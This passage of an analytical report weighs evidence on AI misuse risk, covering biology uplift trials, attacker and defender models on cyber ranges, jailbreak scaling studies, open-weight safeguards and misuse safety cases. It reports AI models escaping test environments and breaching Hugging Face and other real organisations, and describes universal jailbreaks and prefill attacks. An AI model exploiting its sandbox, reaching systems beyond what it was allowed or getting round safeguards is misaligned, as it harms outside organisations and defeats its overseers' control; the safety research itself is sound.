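Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17 percent. They had expected the tasks to be much easier, with success rates of 18.8 percent for the internet group and 40.4 percent for the model group. Experts and skilled forecasters also predicted rates that were too high, at 12 and 27 percent. At the observed rates, a trial would need about 350 people in each group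 to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

The trial gives much better evidence against very large effects. If models had made success five times as likely, about 25 people in the model group should have finished, but only four did. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as their example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial rules out a fivefold uplift for similar novices using the same models for eight weeks, but a doubling of their success rate remains possible.

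### The protocol-writing result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible step-by-step laboratory instructions (a protocol) for recovering a virus as those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It checked the scale by carrying out selected protocols in a laboratory.

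Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making a novice "almost five times more likely" to succeed, but the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so the same odds ratio can mean very different increases in the probability of success, depending on how many people succeed without the model. AISI reports the result without the groups' success rates, so the table shows what an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean at three possible rates.

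| Success with internet only | Success with a model | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

A fair comparison of the two trials uses odds for both. In the laboratory trial, the odds ratio was about 0.8 for the main outcome and 1.8 for cell culture, the highest of the four main tasks. The protocol-writing effect is still much larger.

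Both results can be correct because the tasks leave different amounts of work to the person. According to AISI, models began to write feasible protocols without human help in late 2024, so a novice in its study could succeed largely by getting a protocol from the model and submitting it. A novice in a laboratory with the same protocol still has most of the work to do. CSIS therefore treats AISI's figure as evidence about writing protocols, not about producing anything.

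Better protocols also raise the final success rate only if people would otherwise fail for lack of a good protocol. Hong and colleagues' internet group had eight weeks to find instructions online, which may have been enough time to make up much of the difference. The model group's lead in starting tasks and reaching intermediate steps fits this explanation, since the model seems to have helped most early on. Chance may also explain some of the contrast. Even if models had doubled the final success rate, the laboratory trial would probably have missed that effect, while AISI would still have found its larger effect on protocol writing.

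Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. Such successes show uplift only if people without AI do worse. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 42 of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

### Why trial results age

A null result in an uplift trial becomes outdated for the same reasons as a model's failure on a benchmark. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial began with o3, Gemini 2.5 and the Claude 4 models. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so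 its figure doesn't measure the effect of 2026 models.

In the laboratory trial, molecular cloning was the only task on which the model group did worse, and the models made frequent errors on it. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised biology systems make far fewer errors of this kind. Better cloning results alone would have had a limited effect, because only 14 of the 77 people in the model group succeeded at virus production. Even if everyone had succeeded at cloning, at most 18 percent could have completed the core sequence. A large rise in completions would require better results on both tasks.

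The people using the models will change too. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, which a novice might do to check whether an experiment is going well. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice may help less than expected unless people also learn to ask better questions.

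Anthropic's own trials suggest that uplift grows with capability. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, the uplift ratios on a virus-reconstruction exercise rise from 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The last two are too close to separate without knowing how many people took part, which the review lists as not provided. Results can also vary between trials of the same model. On drafting acquisition plans, Sonnet 3.7 had a significant uplift of 2.1 in one Anthropic trial and an insignificant 1.5 in a later one, a much larger difference than the one between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 on the virus exercise.

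Newer trials fill only part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues published in the same month as Hong and colleagues and used models of the same generation. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports a test of biologists with doctorates. Those with access to models averaged 0.64 on a written planning task, about 1.7 times the 0.37 averaged by those with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable. This suggests that trained people gain something from recent models, but the test again covered only written work. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

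No comparable laboratory trial has tested experts, who may gain more because they can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. CSIS describes AI as supplying some of the resources an attacker lacks. A state laboratory or a trained insider already has most of those resources and might lack only the ones a model can supply. In August 2026, researchers used specialised AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they made and tested were viable. The work took expert staff and extensive laboratory testing, and it doesn't measure uplift because it had no comparison group. But it shows that Hong and colleagues' result for novices can't be used to judge what a well-equipped team could do.

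A large uplift figure can also become outdated, because the ratio depends on the comparison group. If ordinary web searches start to include better AI answers, people in the internet group will do better, and U will fall even though attackers have become more capable. Trials should therefore report the success rate in each group as well as the ratio.

### Testing people and models together

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to routinely run their three-way comparison of people, models and the two together. In a safety trial, missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, which is the error most trials try to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for enough participants to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to run an equivalence test, which requires showing that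 the effect lies within limits set in advance. Hong and colleagues' main result would pass such a test with an upper limit of five but fail with a limit of two.

Trials of this quality are expensive. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours of paid laboratory time in total. At the same attendance, the 700 people needed to detect a doubling reliably would spend more than 100,000 hours in the laboratory. By contrast, AISI's tests of models alone on a cyber range cost a few hundred dollars per run.

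Researchers can't ethically ask participants to build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a safe task that calls on similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as the expertise, tools and materials it needs, and checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This check matters most for dangerous tasks, but it is also hardest to do for them because it requires results from the dangerous task. Researchers can test the method on pairs of safe tasks, but they have to assume that it also works for dangerous ones.

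The proposed standard for a good proxy is also low. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest in one place that the proxy should explain at least 25 percent of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in their more detailed procedure they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6 percent. Most of the difference in uplift between dangerous tasks could then be due to things the proxy doesn't capture.

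The objection about time is perhaps the most serious, since a trial can take months to plan and run while new models keep appearing. Vaccaro and colleagues' answer is to forecast uplift from benchmark scores. They would fit an equation to past trials,

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is the weight that best fits the earlier results. Developers could then estimate the uplift of a new version in a day and keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast exceeds a threshold.

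Researchers do not yet have enough data to fit such an equation. The review contains nine uplift ratios from five evaluations, which used different tasks, participants and scoring rules. Benchmark scores alone also poorly predicted the results of the laboratory trial, in which novices used models including o3. Researchers could get better data by including an older model in every new trial, as Anthropic did when it tested Opus 4 alongside Sonnet 3.7. Differences between trials in tasks or participants would then affect both models' results, so researchers could measure how much uplift had changed from one model to the other.

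## Correcting for defended and real targets

A model that helps attackers still has to help them against somebody's actual network. Take a bank that has read about The Last Ones, where the earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 runs. The chance that an attacker could do the same to the bank is a product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

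P(takeover) = P(entry) × P(route) × P(completion) × P(no containment)

*Entry* means getting inside the network. *Route* means that a chain of weaknesses leads from there to full control. *Completion* means that the model can find that chain and follow it to the end, and *no containment* means that nobody stops it on the way. On The Last Ones, AISI set every probability except completion to 1, because the model started inside, the range had a working route and there were no defenders. The 3 in 10 therefore estimates completion alone. If the bank put entry at 50 percent, route at 80 percent and no containment at 50 percent, multiplying all four would give a 6 percent chance of a takeover instead of 30. Those three figures are invented, and the evidence for realistic values is patchy.

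### How ranges differ from real networks

Some features of a range make the attack easier than a real one, and others make it harder.

| Condition in the test | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attack starts inside the network | Easier | The model skips the break-in |
| The builders guarantee a route to the goal | Easier | A real network may have no usable route |
| Nobody defends the network | Easier | A real intruder may lose access halfway |
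| Alarms have no consequences | Easier | The model can scan and guess passwords freely |
| Time, steps or tokens run out | Harder | A criminal can carry on for weeks |
| The tools are fixed | Harder | A criminal can buy or build others |
| There is one target | Harder | A criminal can try many and keep the weakest |

AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because of the conditions that make AISI's ranges easier. It planned to build defended ranges, partly because the best models would soon do too well on undefended ones for the results to distinguish between them.

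It is easy to overlook that the demonstration attacked only one target. If an attempt would succeed against 2 percent of organisations, an attacker who tried 200 of them would have a 98 percent chance of taking over at least one, although the risk to an average organisation from one attempt would still be 2 percent. A result from one network can therefore understate the danger from criminals who will rob anyone, while overstating the danger to a bank with better defences than that network.

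### Adding AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) studied containment by adding AI defenders to existing ranges and comparing the same attacker's results with and without them. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, received an entry address but no map or passwords for the network. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own machines. Defenders had the network's documentation, administrator passwords and access to its monitoring system.

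The attacker succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of cases without defenders and, by the headline figure, in 0 to 55 percent with them, but these ranges cover different sets of tests. The 41 percent is the share of flags captured across eight networks on MHBench, an open test platform. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defenders to only two of those networks, where the attacker had captured 100 and 67 percent of the flags without them. The 55 percent seems to be the ratio of machines lost on another network with a defender (6) to those lost without one (11). That figure also leaves out the less successful defences.

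On the two MHBench networks, the number of flags captured depended almost entirely on how many machines the defenders covered.

| MHBench network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on one machine achieved little because the attacker got in through another machine with the same flaw. Defenders covering every machine stopped the attack completely, whichever model was defending. On the smaller network, a single central defender secured all six machines within 3 minutes. Without a defender, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag.

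But the score that produced the zeros doesn't measure whether the network still worked. On the 30-machine network, the winning defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A company that did this would shut out its customers along with the intruder. A fairer test would also check whether the servers could still do their work.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two larger ranges, where the defenders had a 30-minute head start. The ranges came from a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments, and some of the company's staff co-wrote the paper.

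| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Health provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 machines in 6 h 53 min | 0 machines in 4 h 39 min |

On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed the staff passwords, which greatly slowed the attacker. However, it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, and the attacker read the new staff passwords in that system's logs. Alias2-mini noticed the intruder after about 20 minutes, compared with 2 hours for Opus 4.6, but it changed no passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine, so the attacker did as well as it had with no defender.

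The comparison on the other network isn't equal, so it doesn't show a clear win for the defenders. The undefended attacker took its 16 machines over several sessions, and it took only 3 in the first, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes. Both defended runs ended within 7 hours, after the attacker had stalled. Opus 4.6 probably helped, since it detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini contributed almost nothing. It put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network, while strong passwords and limits on login attempts, both there from the start, kept the attacker out.

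### Why there is no general discount

The effect of defenders varied too much across these tests for a single factor to correct every result from an undefended range. Dividing the attacker's score with a defender by its score without one gives 0 where defenders covered every MHBench machine, 0.67 for the single defender on the small network, and between 0.9 and 1.05 for single defenders on the large one. On the company network, the factor is 0.55 with Opus 4.6 defending and 1 with alias2-mini.

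The factor varies with how much of the network the defender covers, how early it starts, what the owner had already secured and whether the defender makes a serious mistake. Chance adds more variation, since each defended condition on the larger ranges ran only once. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call for repeated runs. They also think they overestimated how well defenders detect attacks, because their attacker made so much noise.

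A discount measured against one attacker may also be wrong for a stronger one. When ExploitGym switched standard software defences back on, none of the four weakest models' attacks still worked, but 29 percent of Mythos Preview's did. The weak models' results alone would have suggested that the defences stopped every attack.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult as models improve, because the defenders will improve at the same rate. Their experiments can't test this, since Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The results for alias2-mini suggest that attack and defence require different amounts of ability. It captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench but matched Opus 4.6 as a defender there, presumably because securing a known machine is more routine than breaking into an unknown one. It failed as a defender on the company network, where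 it had to decide what mattered. The effect of a stronger model therefore depends on which side has it and how much judgement the defence requires.

### Getting in from outside

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2026) tests the break-in as well as what follows. Its web tasks use 15 real applications containing 110 known flaws, 36 of which the researchers planted. The model receives only the application's address and has to find the flaws itself. In the network tasks, it starts from the exposed addresses of eight simulated company networks and tries to take over as many internal machines as it can. Of the 156 machines, 43 are on an intended route and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services.

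Each of the six models ran in a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model had at most 150 steps for a web task, 500 for a network task and two hours for either. The table gives the average success rate over three attempts, followed by the share of targets on which the model succeeded at least once.

| Model | Web flaws: average | Web flaws: any of 3 | Network targets: average | Network targets: any of 3 |
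|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Opus 4.7's network figures exclude the runs in which it refused to continue, so they describe what it did when it cooperated.

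These rates differ from the chance that an attack succeeds. GPT-5.5 found 28 percent of the web flaws over three attempts, but those 31 flaws were in 12 of the 15 applications. An intruder usually needs only one way in, so 12 in 15 is a better guide to the chance of getting in than 28 percent. But 12 in 15 is still too high an estimate for real applications, because many of the flaws would not let anyone in and the researchers had planted some of them.

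The network figures are shares of machines, and they don't show the large differences between networks. The best agents took over nearly all of some networks and never got past the entry point of others. Agents repeatedly failed to be thorough after an early success. In a task that no model solved, they broke into a company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have taken them further. They also spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness, a problem that would not have shown up on a range without decoys.

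Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with hints, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding the weaknesses. When they told GPT-5.5 which web pages were vulnerable, its average score rose from 16 to 32 percent. A map of the internal network hardly helped, but a list of specific weaknesses raised the network score from 32 to 46 percent. An insider, or a criminal who has bought information about the target, might therefore get better results from the same model than it achieved without hints.

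The agents also found flaws that the researchers had not known about. GPT-5.5 discovered one in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, that might let an attacker gain control of the service. The assumption that an attack route exists always holds in a range, because someone put one there, but widely used software evidently contains some unintended routes too.

### Whether stronger models are quieter

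Several of the Fudan networks have defenses. Some run antivirus software, some contain honeypots (decoy services meant to reveal intruders), and selected networks have a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could alter the file and quickly regain access. But the agents also set off honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs, which might have alerted someone at a real company.

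Noise matters because each conspicuous action gives the defenders another chance to stop the attack. If each one carried a 1 percent risk of ending the attack, an intruder would get through 50 of them 61 percent of the time but 300 of them only 5 percent of the time. A more capable model could therefore be harder to catch because it wastes fewer actions, even if it didn't try to hide. It might also choose less conspicuous actions when the attacker asks for stealth.

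These studies do not provide good evidence for either effect. Liu and colleagues do not break down the honeypot triggers or warnings by model, and their prompt for the network tasks told agents to "iterate aggressively" and keep moving, so even a model capable of stealth had no reason to use it. In the web tasks, only the strongest model visibly used tools for guessing hidden page addresses. These tools help a model find more flaws, but they typically send many requests, which makes the model more noticeable.

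Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues asked for stealth, but Opus 4.6 was still noisy. On the company network, the defender recorded 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. By contrast, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the July intrusion told Fortune (2026) that the agent was somewhat cautious while mapping out what it could do. One observer's description of one intrusion can't establish a trend, especially since the models and targets were different.

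A direct test would run several models on the same monitored network, tell each that detection ends the attempt, and count both the machines compromised and the alerts triggered per compromised machine. Until someone reports such results for the model in question, it is safer not to assume either that defenders will detect a stronger model's attack in time or that they will miss it.

### A test on a real cloud platform

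The builders of a range decide how good its alarms are. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week test with more realistic alarms. AISI pointed several models at a staging copy of its own research platform, where engineers try out changes before they go live. The copy held no real data, but its detection systems and defences exactly matched those of the live platform, and nobody had planted any flaws in it.

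AISI assumed the attacker already had the access of an ordinary researcher. It tried three methods: a model reviewed the source code, an agent probed the platform on its own, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. Both the autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model found a serious misconfiguration that AISI had not known about. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other researchers' work and data without those researchers doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens.

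The source-code review produced the most reports of serious flaws and the least reliable ones. Some described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that other code already handled. An attacker who had stolen the code would also have to separate real flaws from false reports, probably without help from an engineer who knew the system. The number of flaws reported from source code is therefore a poor estimate of the number of usable attack routes.

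Whether the autonomous agent was detected depended on the alerting system. A basic commercial system flagged none of its activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

The test does not measure entry, and it still does not give a value for containment, because AISI does not say whether anyone tried to stop the agent after an alert or how long that would have taken. But it is good evidence that a real platform, run by people who study this threat, can contain a route that a model can find and follow. Because AISI tested only one platform and does not give the number of attempts, the result can't be turned into a rate for cloud systems in general.

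### Real organisations breached during tests

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed other outside systems.

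The two companies' responses illustrate the difference between detecting an attack and containing it. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had several warning signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping from their test environments, but it missed some and failed to act on others. Hugging Face evidently responded before it heard from OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws its timeline from an OpenAI talk, reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to. The intruders had been inside by then, so the response limited the breach but did not prevent it.

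Much of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The warning signs from earlier weeks fall outside that period.

Later in July, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. It found that in six runs, three models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the models had ordinary capture-the-flag tasks and had been told that their surroundings were simulated and offline. This was false because outside suppliers had misconfigured the test environments. By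 the time Anthropic published its findings, it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

These incidents show that entry, route, completion and no containment can all occur together against a real organisation. No range builder had guaranteed a route into these organisations, and some of the organisations were unaware that anything was happening. The Anthropic cases also resemble misuse in one respect, because the models were following an instruction to attack a target and were wrong only about what the target was. A person could deliberately give a model the same false description.

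Calculating how often such breaches succeed requires the number of real organisations that the models tried to enter, and that number is missing. The headlines would be the same if the models had breached 3 of 10 organisations, a rate of 30 percent, or 3 of 1,000, a rate of 0.3 percent. Dividing 6 by 141,006 gives about 0.004 percent, but that is not a success rate. The 141,006 runs are those in which a model might have had internet access, and in most of them it may never have tried to enter a real system.

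A separate problem is that the models came across these organisations while pursuing a task, so they aren't a random sample of companies, or even of companies of a particular kind. Hugging Face, for example, attracted attention because its datasets might have held the answers to the test. Organisations that are easy to reach, or easy to enter once reached, are likely to be overrepresented. Successful attempts are also more likely to be recorded, because a breach prompts an investigation, while a failed attempt may leave nothing that anyone looks for. Failures do sometimes come to light, as in AISI's own July incident, where the agents' attempts on real targets failed.

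The incidents show that models can succeed against targets nobody built for them, but not whether a model could breach the bank's own network. To find out, the bank could do what AISI did and commission an attack on a faithful copy of its systems, but with its usual security staff responding and not warned in advance. Estimating a success rate for organisations in general would require the same test on a random sample, with every failure recorded. Even if a model failed at all 60 organisations in such a sample, the true success rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

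## Correcting for safeguards, access and volume of use

Most people who might misuse an advanced model can reach it only through its developer's service, where safeguards apply. A model tested without those safeguards can therefore do more for an attacker than the public version would. In AISI's capability tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes took over The Last Ones, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's warning that such tests do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get. In a separate test of the safeguards, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many requests. It produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

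OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5 blocked every attempt on ExploitGym, but nobody was trying to bypass them. A claim that safeguards held therefore means little without information on how hard anyone tried to break them.

### When to test with safeguards on

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two safety cases that a developer can make for releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to help an attacker. The developer should test this on the model without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Once the model has dangerous capabilities, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards are good enough, which requires testing the service with them on.

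If a model fails at a task without safeguards, after elicitation at least as good as the attacker's, the deployed service won't help that attacker with it either. If red-teamers succeed with safeguards on, they have shown that the model has the skill and that a user can access it. A failure with safeguards on is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill or the safeguards may have blocked it through a refusal or a filter.

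AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so the existence of a jailbreak no longer distinguishes a well-protected service from a poorly protected one. The time experts need to find one is more informative. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is broader than the evidence, since AISI compared two models on biological misuse. Davies also reports that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones, so the time measured for biology can't be used in an estimate for cyber attacks or fraud.

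### The capability gap

Estimating the strength of safeguards would be easier if more capable models were reliably harder to jailbreak. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, in versions that no longer refused harmful tasks, and the targets were 29 models, including closed ones such as OpenAI's o3. The attacker had up to 25 attempts to get the target to comply with each of 50 harmful requests, and Panfilov and colleagues recorded the success rate of the best of four attack methods.

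The measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell rapidly once the target scored higher than the strongest attacker.

For a single target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

logit(success rate) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

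where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The expression in brackets is the capability gap. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for more than a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The slope k determines how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally able. To forecast results for future models, Panfilov and colleagues used k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

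They assumed that a human red-teamer scores 0.898. Against a future model that scores 0.95, the gap is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77. The right-hand side is then 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 11 percent. Against a model with the same score as the red-teamer, the gap is zero and the predicted rate is 31 percent.

The forecast's direction is more believable than its percentages. Panfilov and colleagues also list separate fits for 27 of the targets, and b is positive for 19 of them, whereas the forecast uses a negative value. Without the four targets they excluded from the forecast, the median fit has k of about 1.45 and b of about 1.23. With those values, the same human would succeed 77 percent of the time against the equal model and 53 percent against the stronger one. Success still falls as the target improves, but from a much higher level than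 in the forecast.

### Whether a knowledge benchmark measures resistance

The four excluded targets are three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3 model. All four resisted attacks far better than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict. When attacker and target have equal scores, the separate fits predict a success rate of 5 percent against Llama 2 70B and 94 percent against Qwen2.5 72B, which is almost the same size. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse so readily that it sometimes turned down harmless requests, and trained the smaller Llama 3 against attacks of this kind. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Whatever the exact cause, a developer's choices in safety training can outweigh a large difference in ability.

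AISI's experience supports the same conclusion. Davies reports an R² of only 0.097 between capability benchmarks and resistance to jailbreaks, so capability accounts for about 10 percent of the variation. He attributes the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, for example in separate classifiers and robustness training. Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 for their targets, excluding the four outliers.

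The two figures are compatible if they describe different groups of models. Panfilov and colleagues gave the same safety instructions to all their targets, which ranged enormously in ability, from models with half a billion parameters to the best models of early 2025. Leading commercial services differ less in ability, but companies vary a lot in how much effort they put into safeguards. Testing the safeguards of two such services is a better way to compare them than looking at their benchmark scores.

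MMLU-Pro may also be a poor measure of skill at attacking. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy, and less strongly with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion is part of the skill. Their evidence is weak because more capable models do better at nearly everything, which makes all the correlations high.

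Another problem with the forecast for human testers is that no human took part. Panfilov and colleagues placed an imaginary person on a curve fitted to models that had 25 attempts per request. A real red-teamer can work for weeks, apply a discovery from one request to the next, read what others have published and use a model to generate attacks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn in ways their automated attackers do not. The forecast is a reason to use capable models as red-teamers, but not to assume that human attackers will soon fail.

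The capability gap can also close after release, because a deployed model's ability stays the same while attackers can download better models to use against it. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing services whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

### Open-weight models

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove its safeguards, so they don't need to jailbreak it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can't monitor or ban such users, or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. When OpenAI found problems with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it went back to the previous version. It can't do that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

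Greater ability doesn't protect a model when the attacker controls how it runs. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) compared models of different sizes across 50 open-weight settings and found that larger models were generally no harder to misuse under this condition. This doesn't contradict the capability-gap curve, which applies to an attacker who can only send messages to the target.

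Removing a model's safeguards need not make it less capable. The 22 attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study were open-weight models that no longer refused requests, and their MMLU-Pro scores had changed by at most 4 percentage points. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards is therefore the one to use in estimating misuse, even if the developer reports a high refusal rate. Davies reports that AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

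Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model by removing it from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this filtering has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering could work for cyber attacks, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Where filtering works, it lowers the model's capability, so its effect should show up in a test without safeguards. The testers would also need to fine-tune the model on the missing material, since an attacker could too.

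Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on a closed model can achieve. If a free model can do a task, an attacker blocked on a commercial service can switch to the free one. The safeguards matter most for tasks that only the closed model can do. Such tasks exist because open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but the set changes with each release.

### From a safeguard test to misuse prevented

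Suppose experts need seven hours to jailbreak a service. To decide whether that is enough, a developer has to know how many attackers would give up before then. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a method for estimating this number, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in full.

The method starts with a red-team test. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the protected model, using any input they like. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer), because a jailbroken model sometimes complies but gives worse answers. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

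The developer measures account bans separately, since red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would find fewer weaknesses. In the main test, red-teamers learn when the service would have banned them, and the developer adds a time penalty. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result to account for illegal methods that criminals could use but the red team can't.

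Clymer and colleagues then convert time into risk. They consider novices working alone with less than $30,000, and they count something as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model, for the model without safeguards and for the model with them. (The equation printed for the first of these contains the unprotected model's curve, evidently by mistake.)

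The safeguards enter the calculation by delaying the attacker:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number the attacker makes per day and E(r) is the number of days needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. An attacker reaches the same chance of success as with the unprotected model, but E(r) days later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

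The following figures are invented. They assume 50 attempts a year, each with a 10 percent chance of success if the attacker puts in the days of work needed and no chance otherwise.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers willing to spend that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 180 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Model with safeguards | 120 | 6% | 0.3 |

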